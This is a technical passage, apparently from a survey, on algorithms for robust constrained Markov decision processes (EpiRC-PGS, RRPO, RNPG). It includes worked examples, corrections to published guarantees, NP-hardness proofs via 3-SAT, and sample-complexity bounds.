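In the two-state system of the previous section, where a machine earns reward and incurs cost whenever it runs and the agent can request pauses, the first three targets are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, of which only the last is unattainable. Later targets approach the best value of 1.727, and ten rounds locate it to within 0.002. The inner loop has to be accurate to a few thousandths to reject 1.75, because the policy that requests a pause with probability 0.39 misses that target by only about 0.0065 and exceeds the budget by about the same amount.

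The inner problem is easy in this system because asking more often increases the shortfall and reduces the overrun, so the larger of the two has a single minimum, whereas the Lagrangian had two local optima. In larger problems, the inner loop can't use dynamic programming. The adversary has to pick one violation to count for the whole policy, not a separate one in each state, so the combined problem isn't rectangular even when $U$ is.

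Following one gradient at a time doesn't completely remove the conflict either. Where the shortfall and the overrun are equal, the inner loop can stop if some weighted average of the two gradients gives no direction in which to move, which is the same condition that traps the Lagrangian. If it stops at a poor policy, the outer loop wrongly rejects the target and never tries a higher one, so the final policy may collect much less reward than it could. The designer can still check whether that policy meets the budget, because computing the worst-case cost of a single finished policy is tractable for the usual uncertainty sets.

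The assumptions are fairly light. The two routines can be approximate as long as their errors are bounded, and robust dynamic programming provides such routines for contamination, KL and χ² balls. The uncertainty set can also be a finite list of whole models. At least one policy must meet the budget, and the starting distribution must give every state a positive probability.

Kitamura and colleagues claimed that the returned policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and at most $\varepsilon$ over budget, after a number of robust evaluations that grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, up to logarithmic factors. They have since withdrawn this claim, for reasons the next section explains. If it held, tightening the budget to $b-\varepsilon$ would keep the cost within $b$. For a finite list of models, their bound on total computation also grows as $H^{14}$, a factor of $10^{14}$ at $\gamma=0.9$,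 so it is not useful for predicting running times.

The previous section described tests on small random problems where multiplier methods sometimes failed to find a feasible policy. EpiRC-PGS found one with a good objective value in every setting of those tests. With a single model, it came close to the exact optimum from linear programming. In the two robust settings, the tests compared it only with multiplier methods.

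### RRPO: keeping a target while repairing violations

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* (published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) replaces the bisection with a target $d_0$ that changes during training. RRPO's inputs are a starting policy, a step size $\eta$, a tolerance $\delta$ and a robust evaluation routine. In each round it computes the policy's worst-case reward and cost, and then one of three cases applies:

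1. If the cost is at most $b+\delta$ and the reward is at least $d_0-\delta$, save the policy and set $d_0$ to its reward.
2. If the cost is above $b+\delta$, take a step that lowers it.
3. If the cost is acceptable but the reward is below $d_0-\delta$, take a step that raises the reward.

It returns the saved policy with the highest reward. Both kinds of step use the natural policy gradient, which for reward is

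$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta\,Q(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the worst-case future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a cost step, $Q$ is the worst-case cost and the exponent is negative. The update does not use the number of visits to each state, so it avoids the problem with the first multiplier methods, which used visits from the wrong model.

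As printed, the first case doesn't change the policy, so with exact evaluation the algorithm would repeat that case forever. The RRPO paper describes the algorithm as keeping CRPO's update rule, which takes a reward step when the policy meets its limits, so the trace below adds a reward step to the first case.

### Six rounds on the two-state system

Let $x$ be the probability that the agent asks for a pause, and let $\gamma=0.5$ and the budget be 1.9. Under the worst-case values from the previous section, continuing earns $\tfrac{3}{16}R_U$ more future reward than asking, and asking incurs $\tfrac1{16}C_U$ less future cost than continuing. With $\eta=2$, a cost step multiplies the odds $x/(1-x)$ by $e^{C_U/4}$, and a reward step multiplies them by $e^{-3R_U/4}$.

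Start at $x=0.3$ with $\delta=0.01$ and a target of 0. The worst-case cost is 1.928, which is above 1.91, so the first step lowers it. The odds rise from 0.43 by a factor of $e^{0.482}=1.62$ to 0.69, so $x$ becomes 0.41. Continuing in the same way gives:

| Round | $x$ | Worst-case reward | Worst-case cost | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 1.798 | 1.928 | Lowers the cost |
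| 2 | 0.410 | 1.734 | 1.903 | Saves the policy, sets the target to 1.734, raises the reward |
| 3 | 0.159 | 1.887 | 1.961 | Lowers the cost |
| 4 | 0.236 | 1.837 | 1.943 | Lowers the cost |
| 5 | 0.334 | 1.777 | 1.920 | Lowers the cost |
| 6 | 0.448 | 1.712 | 1.894 | Raises the reward, which is below the target |

The policy saved in round 2 earns slightly more than the best feasible reward of 1.727, but only because the tolerance lets its cost exceed the budget by 0.003. A designer who needs the limit to hold can train with a budget of 1.89. The policy in round 6 meets the budget without any tolerance, but RRPO doesn't save it, because its reward is too far below the target.

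One reward step undoes almost three cost steps, which is why the policy overshoots in round 3. Near the best policy, the ratio is 30/11, or about 2.7, so over a long run with small steps RRPO takes about 2.7 cost steps for every reward step. This ratio acts as a multiplier, but nobody has to choose it, and it changes automatically as the policy moves.

### The correction to RRPO's guarantee

The first submission of *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* claimed that the error shrinks to zero as training continues. The designers corrected the claim during public review, with help from comments from Arnob Ghosh and Toshinori Kitamura, who both work on competing algorithms.

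The mistake was in a bound on how much one policy can gain over another. The bound averages the advantage of the new policy's actions, or how much better each action is than the old policy's average in the same state. The correct bound weights states by how often the new policy visits them under the worst model for the *old* policy, but the rest of the proof requires the visits under the worst model for the *new* policy. The first version switched between the two weightings with a step that is valid only when no advantage is negative.

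Suppose the new policy has an advantage of $+1$ in one state and $-1$ in another. If it spends 60% of its time in the first state and 40% in the second under one model, its average advantage is $+0.2$. If those shares are reversed under the other model, the average is $-0.2$. Multiplying $-0.2$ by a positive factor can't give an upper bound on $+0.2$, so the proof needs an extra term for the distance between the two state-visit distributions.

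Let $c$ be the diameter of the uncertainty set, the largest total variation distance between the rows of any two models in it. In the corrected theorem, the claimed loss of reward after $T$ rounds is of order $1/\sqrt T$ plus a term proportional to $c$, and the tolerance for breaking the cost limit has the same form. The term in $c$ is a floor that further training does not lower, and getting within $\varepsilon$ of it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. The theorem assumes sufficiently accurate evaluation, and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency under its worst model.

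The floor can be high because the extra term in the corrected proof is $2/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the distance between the two sets of visits. At $\gamma=0.9$, models whose rows differ by only 0.01 can have visits that differ by 0.083, so the term can reach 16.5, although no policy can earn more than 10. RRPO's designers also note that an algorithm trained only on the nominal model should have the same kind of error. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that RRPO is better than non-robust training, and the case for RRPO depends on the experiments.

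A worst-case bound can be much too pessimistic about a particular problem. In the two-state system, $c$ is 0.5, which makes the guarantee useless, but the extra term is zero because the worst model for reward is the same for every policy, and so is the worst model for cost.

### RRPO on a slippery grid, a car and a running robot

The first test used a 4-by-6 grid and a discount factor of 0.99. The agent earned 1 for reaching the target, lost 1 for stepping on a brown block, and lost 0.1 for any other move. Hitting a block or leaving the grid incurred a cost of 1, and the total cost had to stay below 0.2. Every move went as intended in training, but the agent sometimes slipped in testing.

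RRPO learned a long path that stays away from the blocks, and CRPO, trained without an uncertainty set, learned the short path beside them. The short path is risky because an agent that hits a block goes back to the start and has to pass the blocks again. If a path has one square where the agent hits a block with probability $p$, it hits a block $p/(1-p)$ times on average before getting through. Ignoring discounting, a limit of 0.2 allows $p$ to be at most 1/6.

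A KL ball around the training grid would not have protected against slips, because slips have probability 0 in that grid and a KL ball allows no new outcomes. RRPO instead used a ball in the 2-norm (the square root of the sum of squared differences), which does allow them.

In the second test, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Each step at a speed above 0.06 had a cost of 1. Both algorithms reached the goal under normal gravity (0.0025), but when gravity was 20% stronger (0.003), RRPO's cost was much lower than CRPO's.

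The third test compared RRPO with other robust methods on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a limit of 0.25 on the total energy cost. A robust policy gradient without a constraint ran fastest but broke the limit. RRPO and a robust multiplier method both kept to the limit, and RRPO earned more reward. The rewards of a version of CRPO with robust evaluation varied much more than RRPO's, partly because CRPO draws its final policy at random. This supports keeping a record of the best policy. The evidence for the three-case rule is weaker, since three tasks are too few to show how often the rule gets stuck.

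### RNPG: one objective with a built-in switch

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, avoid both the bisection and the moving target. Ganguly and colleagues presented the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, and the details here come from its first version, from May of that year. In the notation used here, their algorithm RNPG solves

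$$\min_\pi\;\max\Big\{\frac{H-R_U(\pi)}{M},\;\;C_U(\pi)-b+\xi\Big\}.$$

The first term is the policy's distance from the highest conceivable reward, divided by a large fixed number $M$. The second is the overrun on a budget tightened by $\xi$. When the cost is clearly over the tightened budget, the second term is larger, because dividing by $M$ makes the first one small. When the cost is under it, the second term is negative and only the reward matters. (The original calls the scale $\lambda$, but the algorithm never adjusts it, so it is not a Lagrange multiplier.)

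RNPG takes as inputs $M$, $\xi$, a step size and a robust evaluation routine. In each round, it finds the larger term and computes its gradient. It then chooses the policy that best reduces this term, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the current policy to keep each step short. RNPG returns a single policy, not a mixture.

The guarantee depends on the slack $\xi$. Suppose the best policy has a worst-case cost of at most $b-\xi$, and set $M=2H/\xi$. At the best policy, the first term is at most $H/M=\xi/2$ and the second is at most 0. If a policy comes close enough to minimising the maximum, the maximum is at most $\xi$, so $C_U-b+\xi\le\xi$ and the policy's cost is within the budget. Its reward gap to the best policy is the remaining optimisation error multiplied by $M$. Ganguly and colleagues claim that finding a policy with no violation and a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best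 takes on the order of $1/(\varepsilon^2\xi^2)$ iterations.

Assuming that the best policy has slack is much stronger than assuming that some policy does. As with a single model, the best policy uses the whole budget whenever the limit binds, at least for a rectangular set and a starting distribution that covers every state. This follows from the robust Bellman equation, which guarantees that some small change to the action probabilities raises the worst-case reward of a policy with slack, unless that reward is already the highest any policy can earn. The earlier argument doesn't work here because it mixed occupancy measures.

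In the two-state system, the best feasible policy has a cost of exactly 1.9, which leaves no slack. If a designer sets $\xi=0.1$ anyway, with $M=40$, the minimum is at $x=0.83$, where the cost is 1.81 and the reward is 1.525, compared with 1.727 for the best feasible policy. RNPG keeps the cost within the limit, but it has effectively solved a problem with a tighter limit.

When the limit does matter, the result for unknown slack applies, with $\xi=0$ and $M=2H/\varepsilon$. The claimed reward gap and cost overrun are each at most $\varepsilon$ after a number of iterations that grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. The iteration bound claimed for EpiRC-PGS depends on $\varepsilon$ in the same way, but RNPG's bound depends less on the number of states and the length of the horizon.

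Both results also need a condition on the uncertainty set. For some $\beta<1$, every allowed row $p$ and its nominal row $p_0$ must satisfy

$$\gamma\,p(s')\le\beta\,p_0(s')\quad\text{for every next state }s'.$$

No model in the set may therefore multiply any nominal transition probability by $1/\gamma$ or more. At $\gamma=0.5$, a probability can almost double, and the two-state system qualifies with $\beta=0.75$. At $\gamma=0.9$, a fault probability of 0.05 can rise to just under 0.056, and at $\gamma=0.99$ to just under 0.0505. The condition excludes the machine whose fault rate doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, and any outcome that the nominal model never produces. A longer horizon requires the set to be closer to a single model.

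### RNPG's tests and running times

Ganguly and colleagues compared their method, RNPG, with EpiRC-PGS and with a version of RNPG that uses a squared-distance penalty instead of the KL penalty. On a six-state river problem, where a swimmer earns rewards at both ends and the danger grows towards one of them, RNPG was the only method that found a feasible policy. On a random problem with 15 states and 20 actions, RNPG's policy was feasible and earned more reward than both competitors. They also tested a neural-network version of RNPG on CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. This version was the only method that met the constraint in testing, and it earned more reward than a robust version of CRPO.

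They used no slack and set $M=50$ in all of these tests, and they conclude that $M$ needs no tuning. But a policy that minimizes the formula above can exceed the budget by up to $H/M$. With $M=50$, that is 0.2 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 4 at $\gamma=0.995$. This value may be adequate for these tasks, but a designer with a tight budget and a long horizon should raise it.

The running times, in seconds, come from a desktop computer without a graphics processor:

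| Task | RNPG | EpiRC-PGS, γ = 0.9 | EpiRC-PGS, γ = 0.99 | EpiRC-PGS, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 48.6 | 190.5 | 228.7 | 290.2 |
| Random problem | 78.4 | 290.2 | 316.2 | 453.1 |
| Frozen lake | 160.3 | 453.7 | 561.5 | 620.1 |
| Garbage collector | 177.1 | 344.9 | 400.1 | 489.5 |

At $\gamma=0.9$, RNPG was between 1.9 and 3.9 times as fast. The accompanying text gives speed-ups of 5 and 8 times on the random problem, but the times work out to 3.7 and 5.8. The comparisons at higher discount factors are also hard to interpret, because the table has only one time per task for RNPG and doesn't state the discount factor used. This matters because robust evaluation takes longer at higher discount factors for any method.

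Ganguly and colleagues attribute RNPG's time saving mainly to the absence of a bisection, which is a plausible but incomplete explanation. EpiRC-PGS ran 10 outer rounds of 100 inner steps, or 1,000 policy updates, and RNPG's published learning curves also cover 1,000 iterations. If the timed runs had the same length, RNPG was faster because each step took less time, not because it took fewer steps. A hundred inner steps may also be too few for EpiRC-PGS, which could explain why it failed on the river after succeeding in its designers' tests.

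They also argue that bisection works only with perfect estimates, but the analysis of EpiRC-PGS allows for errors. An evaluation error of bounded size adds at most twice that size to the final error. The concern is more serious with neural networks, whose errors have no known bound. One badly wrong estimate can make the search discard the half of the interval that contains the answer, and the search never returns to that half. RNPG can recover from a bad estimate because it evaluates the policy again in the next round.

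## Computational hardness and the corrected guarantees

The guarantee for EpiRC-PGS relied on a theorem that its inner loop, which minimises the larger of the reward shortfall and the cost overrun, can stop only at the best policy. That theorem is wrong. Kitamura and colleagues trace the error to Equation (37) in an erratum at the head of the epigraph paper.

### The false equation

At most policies, one violation in one model is the largest, and the inner loop follows its gradient. Where several tie, each of their gradients is a valid direction, and so is any weighted average of them. All of these are called subgradients. The proof showed that if a policy is not the best, each tied gradient by itself points to an improvement. It needed the same for every weighted average, and Equation (37) supplied this step by assuming that

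$$\min_{y\in Y}\max_{x\in X}\langle x,y\rangle=\min_{y\in\mathrm{conv}(Y)}\max_{x\in X}\langle x,y\rangle.$$

Here $Y$ stands for the tied gradients, $X$ for the available policies, and $\mathrm{conv}(Y)$ for $Y$ together with all weighted averages of its elements. The erratum refutes the equation with $Y=\{-1,1\}$ and $X=[-1,1]$. The best choice is $x=1$ for $y=1$ and $x=-1$ for $y=-1$, and the product is 1 both times, so the left side is 1. But $\mathrm{conv}(Y)$ also contains 0, the average of $-1$ and $1$, which makes every product 0, so the right side is 0. In terms of policies, the gradients from two models can be equal in size and opposite in sign for the same action probability. Either gradient alone gives a useful step, but their average is zero, so descent stops.

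Theorem 4 of the epigraph paper, which concerns the inner loop, therefore fails. Corollary 1, the paper's main result, and the bound on robust evaluations from the previous section depend on it, so they fail too.

### Subgradient dominance

The property that the proof tried to establish is called subgradient dominance. A function has it if the slope at any point is at least proportional to the distance still to fall, so that the ground can be flat only at the bottom. Write $J_U(\pi)$ for the worst-case cost that the algorithm wants to make small and $G(\pi)$ for the largest first-order decrease available at $\pi$, measured with the least helpful subgradient. The property requires a constant $D$ such that, for every policy,

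$$J_U(\pi)-\min_{\pi'}J_U(\pi')\;\le\;D\,G(\pi).$$

When descent stops, $G(\pi)$ is 0, so the policy is optimal. The inner loop of EpiRC-PGS fits this form because the shortfall and each overrun count as separate cost functions, and the adversary picks the worst of them along with the worst transitions.

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, whose 2026 paper the erratum cites, found a separate error in a 2023 proof by Qiuhao Wang, Chin Pang Ho and Marek Petrik. Their proof was meant to establish the property for unconstrained robust MDPs with any compact uncertainty set. When costs are non-negative, one step uses a quantity that is never positive as an upper bound on a policy's distance from the optimum, which is never negative, so the step can hold only if the policy is already optimal.

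### Three states and two models

A repaired proof can't exist either, because Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues give a counterexample with three states, two actions and no budget. Each step in state $s_3$ costs 1 and every other step is free. A run starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with probability 0.45 each and in $s_3$ with probability 0.1, and $\gamma=0.9$. The uncertainty set contains two models, which are mirror images of each other:

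| State and action | Next state in model A | Next state in model B |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$, action $a_1$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
| $s_1$, action $a_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_1$ |
| $s_2$, action $a_1$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
| $s_2$, action $a_2$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
| $s_3$, either action | $s_2$ | $s_1$ |

An agent that always takes $a_1$ never enters $s_3$ unless it starts there, so its cost is 0.1 in both models, the lowest possible. An agent that always takes $a_2$ also incurs a cost once, one step later, if it starts in $s_1$ under model A or in $s_2$ under model B, so its total cost is $0.1+0.45\times0.9=0.505$.

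Suppose the second agent takes $a_1$ with a small probability $x$ in state $s_1$. Under model A, this slightly delays the cost and lowers the total by about $0.04x$. Under model B, the agent would otherwise spend about nine of its ten discounted steps in $s_1$ at zero cost. Each $a_1$ now moves it to $s_2$, from where $a_2$ takes it into $s_3$ again, so the cost rises by about $7.3x$. Taking $a_1$ in $s_2$ has the same effect with the models swapped. Every small change therefore raises the cost in at least one model, which raises the worst-case cost.

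Descent started at this policy oscillates near it. If a step slightly raises the probability of $a_1$ in $s_1$, model B becomes the worst case. The next step reverses that change and may slightly raise the probability of $a_1$ in $s_2$, which makes model A the worst case. With a small enough step size $\eta$, no action probability moves more than $3\eta$ from its starting value. Lowering the cost from 0.505 to 0.1 by raising the probability of $a_1$ equally in both states would require passing through policies that cost up to 1.94.

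### No other method is efficient in general

The trap catches descent, and a different search might avoid it. But Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-case cost is NP-hard for a finite list of models, for every

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma^3}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ the threshold is about 3.6, and no policy can cost more than 10. Earlier hardness results mostly concerned evaluating a policy or finding an exact optimum. Here a policy is easy to evaluate, since the designer can run through the list, but even a rough answer is hard to find.

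The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a robust MDP. The puzzle gives a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$" and asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all of them. It is one of the standard NP-hard problems. The uncertainty set has one model per clause, and a run goes as follows:

1. Under model $m$, the run moves from the start to a state for clause $m$.
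2. The agent picks one of the clause's three entries and moves to the state for that variable.
3. There it picks true or false. If the choice satisfies the entry, the rest of the run is free. If not, every later step costs 1.

Many clauses share the state for a variable, and the agent's choice there depends only on that state, so a policy amounts to a single assignment for the whole puzzle. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the corresponding policy costs 0 under every model. If none does, a policy can still randomise, but rounding each variable to its more likely value leaves at least one clause unsatisfied. In all three of that clause's variable states, the agent makes the wrong choice with probability at least one half, so the cost under that clause's model is at least half of $\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$, or 3.6. A method with error smaller than this would tell the two cases apart and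 solve the puzzle.

The other hardness result applies directly to robust constrained MDPs with (s,a)-rectangular transitions and several cost functions. Only the start is uncertain, and the adversary can send the run to any clause state. Each clause $m$ has its own cost function $c_m$, which is $1/(2-\gamma)$ per step in the state of clause $m$, or 0.909 at $\gamma=0.9$. In that clause's variable states, where the run now stays permanently, $c_m$ is 0.909 per step for a choice that satisfies the clause and 1 for one that doesn't. It is zero everywhere else.

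The standing charge of 0.909 makes clause $m$ the worst destination for $c_m$ under every policy, because the cost from there is at least 9.09 and the cost from any other clause is at most 9. Each cost function therefore has its own worst-case model, which reproduces the list of models from the previous proof inside a rectangular set. If a satisfying assignment exists, it gives every cost function a total of 8.18, discounted to the start. Otherwise, at least one total is 8.55 or more under every policy.

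With every budget set to 8.18, some policy is feasible exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Deciding whether an RCMDP has any feasible policy is therefore NP-hard, even with (s,a)-rectangular transitions. The reward does not affect this result because it is the same for every policy. The accuracy threshold for the corresponding optimisation problem is $\gamma^2/(2(2-\gamma))$, about 0.37 at $\gamma=0.9$. This threshold stays below one half for any horizon, so at $\gamma=0.99$, where costs can total 100, the theorem does not rule out an efficient method that is accurate to within 1.

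An agent with memory would have no difficulty in either construction, because it could remember which clause state it had passed through and pick the value that satisfies that clause. The hardness comes from requiring one choice per state, as all the algorithms described so far do.

### How many cost limits the proof needs

The rectangular construction uses one limit per clause, so the number of limits grows with the puzzle. A problem with five limits corresponds to a puzzle with five clauses and at most 15 variables, and a computer can quickly try every assignment (at most 32,768). The proof therefore doesn't show that problems with a small, fixed number of limits are hard.

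With one limit and a rectangular set, feasibility is easy to decide, as an earlier section explained. This paper leaves open whether finding a near-optimal reward within that limit is NP-hard. The erratum states without qualification that near-optimal policies for RCMDPs are NP-hard to find under (s,a)-rectangularity, but the proof does not cover the single-limit case. The guarantee for EpiRC-PGS is still unproven in that case, because even with one limit its inner loop compares two quantities, the shortfall and the overrun, and the guarantee relied on the false equation whenever there were two or more. Nobody has shown, though, that an efficient algorithm for a single limit is impossible.

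The problem is harder when the uncertainty set is a list of whole models. Deciding whether any policy is feasible is then NP-hard even with a single cost limit. The construction with one model per clause shows this with a budget of 1, because the best policy's worst-case cost is either 0 or at least 3.6.

### When descent does succeed

Descent fails when several models tie for worst and no single policy change helps under all of them. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues identify two conditions that prevent this conflict. Either condition gives subgradient dominance if the starting distribution covers every state.

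One condition that keeps descent from getting trapped is that each policy has only one worst transition model, even if several cost functions tie under it. The tied gradients then all use the same visit counts, so averaging them is the same as averaging the cost functions. That leaves an ordinary MDP, where descent doesn't get trapped. This condition covers problems where only the costs are uncertain, and CMDPs with a single model and any number of limits.

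Alternatively, one of the tied models may have a future cost at least as high as the others' after every state and action. An action that improves on the policy in that model also does so in the others. (s,a)-rectangular and r-rectangular sets always contain such a model because the adversary can combine the worst rows into one model.

The three-state example has no such model. After $a_2$ in $s_1$ the future cost is higher in model A, and after $a_2$ in $s_2$ it is higher in model B. Suppose the designer enlarges the set so the adversary can take each row from either model. Always taking $a_2$ now has a worst-case cost of 4.79, because both states lead to $s_3$, while always taking $a_1$ still costs 0.1. The larger set makes the problem easier because switching to $a_1$ now helps immediately in both states, which removes the trap.

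Under either condition, the number of updates that descent needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. The bound also contains $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{18}$ at $\gamma=0.9$, so it establishes convergence but is too loose to predict running time. Neither condition covers s-rectangular sets. Dynamic programming solves s-rectangular problems that have no budget, and the authors conjecture, but do not prove, that descent does too.

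Rectangular transition uncertainty is no longer sufficient once the problem has a cost limit, because the adversary then also chooses which limit counts, and that choice is fixed for the whole run. Two limits can tie at a policy but have different worst-case transitions, in which case neither condition is guaranteed to hold.

A designer can remove the difficulty by letting the adversary choose a limit afresh at every step. Treat $(1-\gamma)b_n$ as the per-step allowance of limit $n$ and define a single cost

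$$\bar c(s,a)=\max_n\big[c_n(s,a)-(1-\gamma)b_n\big].$$

If a policy's worst-case total of $\bar c$ is at most 0, the policy meets every limit, and minimising that total is an ordinary robust MDP problem. This test is safe, but it can reject policies that meet every limit. Suppose one action costs 1 per step on the first limit only, another costs 1 per step on the second only, and both budgets are 5 at $\gamma=0.9$. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin meets both limits exactly, but $\bar c$ is 0.5 for either action, so the total is 5 and the test rejects the policy.

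Under these conditions, EpiRC-PGS keeps its guarantee for constrained problems with a single model and for problems with (s,a)- or r-rectangular sets and no budget. The epigraph paper had also claimed the guarantee for robust constrained problems. Outside those two cases, a target that the bisection accepts is still attainable, but a target it rejects may be attainable too.

### RNPG and RRPO against the hard instances

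The theorems for RNPG and RRPO both have conditions that the hard instances violate. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues do not call either theorem false, and the erratum contains no such claim.

RNPG requires that no model in the set multiply a nominal transition probability by $1/\gamma$ or more. In the rectangular construction, the adversary can send the run to any clause state with certainty, so at $\gamma=0.9$ the nominal model would have to give each clause state a probability above 0.9. Two clauses are enough to make that impossible. The condition does real work, because RNPG's other original assumption, that the best policy leaves some slack, would not exclude the puzzle. With budgets of 8.36 in place of 8.18, a solvable puzzle leaves slack of 0.18 and an unsolvable one is still infeasible. If slack were enough, RNPG would solve 3-SAT efficiently. (Arnob Ghosh is a co-author of both the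 RNPG paper and the hardness paper.)

The later version of the RNPG paper by Ganguly and colleagues adds the assumption that one policy minimises RNPG's objective, the larger of the scaled reward shortfall and the cost overrun, from every starting state. Robust MDPs on rectangular sets have one policy that is best from every starting state when there is no budget, but adding a budget can easily make the best policy depend on where the agent starts. In the two-state system of the earlier sections, with a scale of 40 and no slack, an agent that starts with the machine running should ask for a pause with probability 0.39. If it starts with the machine paused, it should never ask, because its cost can't exceed 1 and the budget is 1.9.

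The proof seems to need even more than this. It uses the new assumption to conclude that, on whichever term is currently largest, the best policy does at least as well as the current one from every state. But a policy that minimises the larger of two terms can be worse on one of them. Ganguly and colleagues leave relaxing the last two assumptions to future work. They did not enforce the limit on transition probabilities in their experiments, so RNPG's results there do not depend on the theorem and provide little evidence for or against it.

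The error floor in RRPO's corrected theorem grows with the diameter of the uncertainty set, and at $\gamma=0.9$ it can already be uninformative at a diameter of 0.01. In the rectangular construction, the run can go to different clauses with probability 1 under two different models, so the diameter is 1, the largest possible. The theorem in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* therefore gives no useful guarantee on the hard instances and does not conflict with the hardness result. Ganguly and colleagues, who designed a competing method, also argue that a robust version of CRPO may have no finite-time guarantee even with finitely many states. Their claim is about CRPO, which lacks RRPO's reward target.

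### Checking a policy is still easy

All these results concern the search for a policy. If the designer knows the nominal probabilities, checking a finished policy on a rectangular set still takes only one run of the robust Bellman equation per limit. Starting each run from the largest possible cost, $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, is best because the estimates then fall towards the true worst case and never go below it, so the designer can stop as soon as one is within the budget. If a run starts from 0, the estimates rise towards the worst case, and the designer has to add the remaining error before comparing them with the budget.

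NP-hard problems often have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. In the rectangular construction, checking a proposed policy for a puzzle with a thousand clauses takes a thousand evaluations, but finding a policy that passes may be infeasible. A designer can therefore train with RRPO, RNPG, EpiRC-PGS or a plain multiplier method without relying on its theorem, and accept the resulting policy only if it passes the check. If no policy passes, the designer may not be able to tell whether the limits are impossible to meet or the search was poor.

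Solving a linear programme for any single model in the set, such as the nominal one, gives an upper bound on the robust optimum. This holds because a policy that meets the limits under every model also meets them under the nominal one, and its worst-case reward is no higher than its nominal reward. If the nominal problem is infeasible, so is the robust one. For the two-state system with a nominal pause probability of 0.5, the programme gives a bound of 1.9. A designer who has certified the policy that earns 1.727 therefore knows, without any guarantee from the training algorithm, that no other feasible policy can earn more than 10% above it.

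## How much data a robust cost guarantee needs

A designer who knows the nominal transition probabilities can check a policy exactly, but most designers have only samples. Every worst-case cost they compute therefore contains an estimation error, and a policy that appears to meet its budget may exceed it by as much as that error. The number of samples needed to make the error small depends heavily on where the samples come from.

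### Simulators, live learning and fixed datasets

The most convenient source of data is a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a random next state, which theorists call a generative model. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) points out that it removes the need for exploration, because the designer can query a state without steering the system into it. The usual measure is sample complexity, the number of queries an algorithm needs to return a good policy with probability at least $1-\delta$. A policy is good if its reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best and its cost is within a stated margin of the budget, regardless of what happened during training.

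In online learning, the agent learns by acting in the environment over repeated runs, and its performance during learning counts. Regret is the total gap, over all runs, between the worst-case reward of the best feasible policy and that of the agent's policy. Cumulative violation is the total amount by which the agent's policies exceed the budget. In some analyses, runs under budget cancel runs over it, so an agent that alternates between 1 over and 1 under has a total violation of 0. The stricter version counts only the overruns. An algorithm succeeds if both totals grow more slowly than the number of runs, because the average per run then falls to zero.

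In offline learning, the designer has a fixed dataset recorded under another policy and can't collect more. Sample complexity is again the measure, but any guarantee also needs an assumption about which states the data cover.

### What a cost limit and robustness each cost

Let $H$ be the number of steps in a run, or $1/(1-\gamma)$ in a discounted problem, so that costs between 0 and 1 per step add up to at most $H$. When a simulator is available, two simpler problems are useful for comparison.

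The first is a CMDP with a single model, for which Vaswani and colleagues proved sample bounds for two kinds of guarantee. If the policy may exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$, about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough for $S$ states and $A$ actions, the same as with no cost limit. If the policy must stay within the budget, the number rises to $SAH^5/(\zeta^2\varepsilon^2)$, where $\zeta$ is the slack between the budget and the lowest achievable cost.

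The two bounds differ because adding a safety margin reduces reward. The reward lost per unit of margin is the multiplier, which can be as high as $H/\zeta$. A designer who wants to lose at most $\varepsilon$ in reward can therefore use a margin of only $\varepsilon\zeta/H$. The cost estimates must be accurate to within that margin, so replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon\zeta/H$ in the first bound gives the second.

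The other comparison is with a robust MDP that has no cost budget. *Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Clavier, Le Pennec and Geist, 2023) gives a bound of about $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ simulator samples for a family of uncertainty sets that includes total variation balls. When the set is small enough, $H^4$ drops to $H^3$, and the bound has the same order as for a non-robust MDP.

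### RCVI: planning with the remaining budget

Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) claim the first sample bound for the full robust constrained problem that doesn't assume a ready-made solver, in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*. Their algorithm, robust constrained value iteration (RCVI), plans for runs of fixed length $H$ and lets the policy depend on the remaining budget.

They show by example that this memory can matter. Suppose that at the start of each episode a machine receives a job with nominal probability 0.5, and the job brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The agent then either runs the machine, for the same reward and cost, or rests it. The budget is 1 and the total variation radius is 0.05. An agent that remembers the start runs the machine only if there was no job, so every episode has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. An agent without memory has to allow for a job probability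 of 0.55, so it can run the machine with probability at most 0.45. If the job probability is actually 0.45, its expected reward is 0.90, a loss of 0.10. Ganguly and Ghosh get half this loss because their adversary uses only half of the radius. With a single model there is no loss, since running the machine half the time gives an expected reward of 1.

RCVI takes the radius, the accuracy $\varepsilon$ and a grid of possible remaining budgets, and works as follows, restated for costs:

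1. For every state, action and step of the run, query the simulator $N$ times, estimate the nominal row and put a ball around it.
2. Start at the last step and work backwards. For every state and remaining budget, compute each action's worst-case future reward and its worst-case overrun at the end of the run.
3. Choose the action probabilities with the highest reward whose expected overrun is at most $(H-h+1)\varepsilon$ at step $h$. This is a linear programme with one constraint.
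4. If no action meets that condition, take the action with the highest reward.

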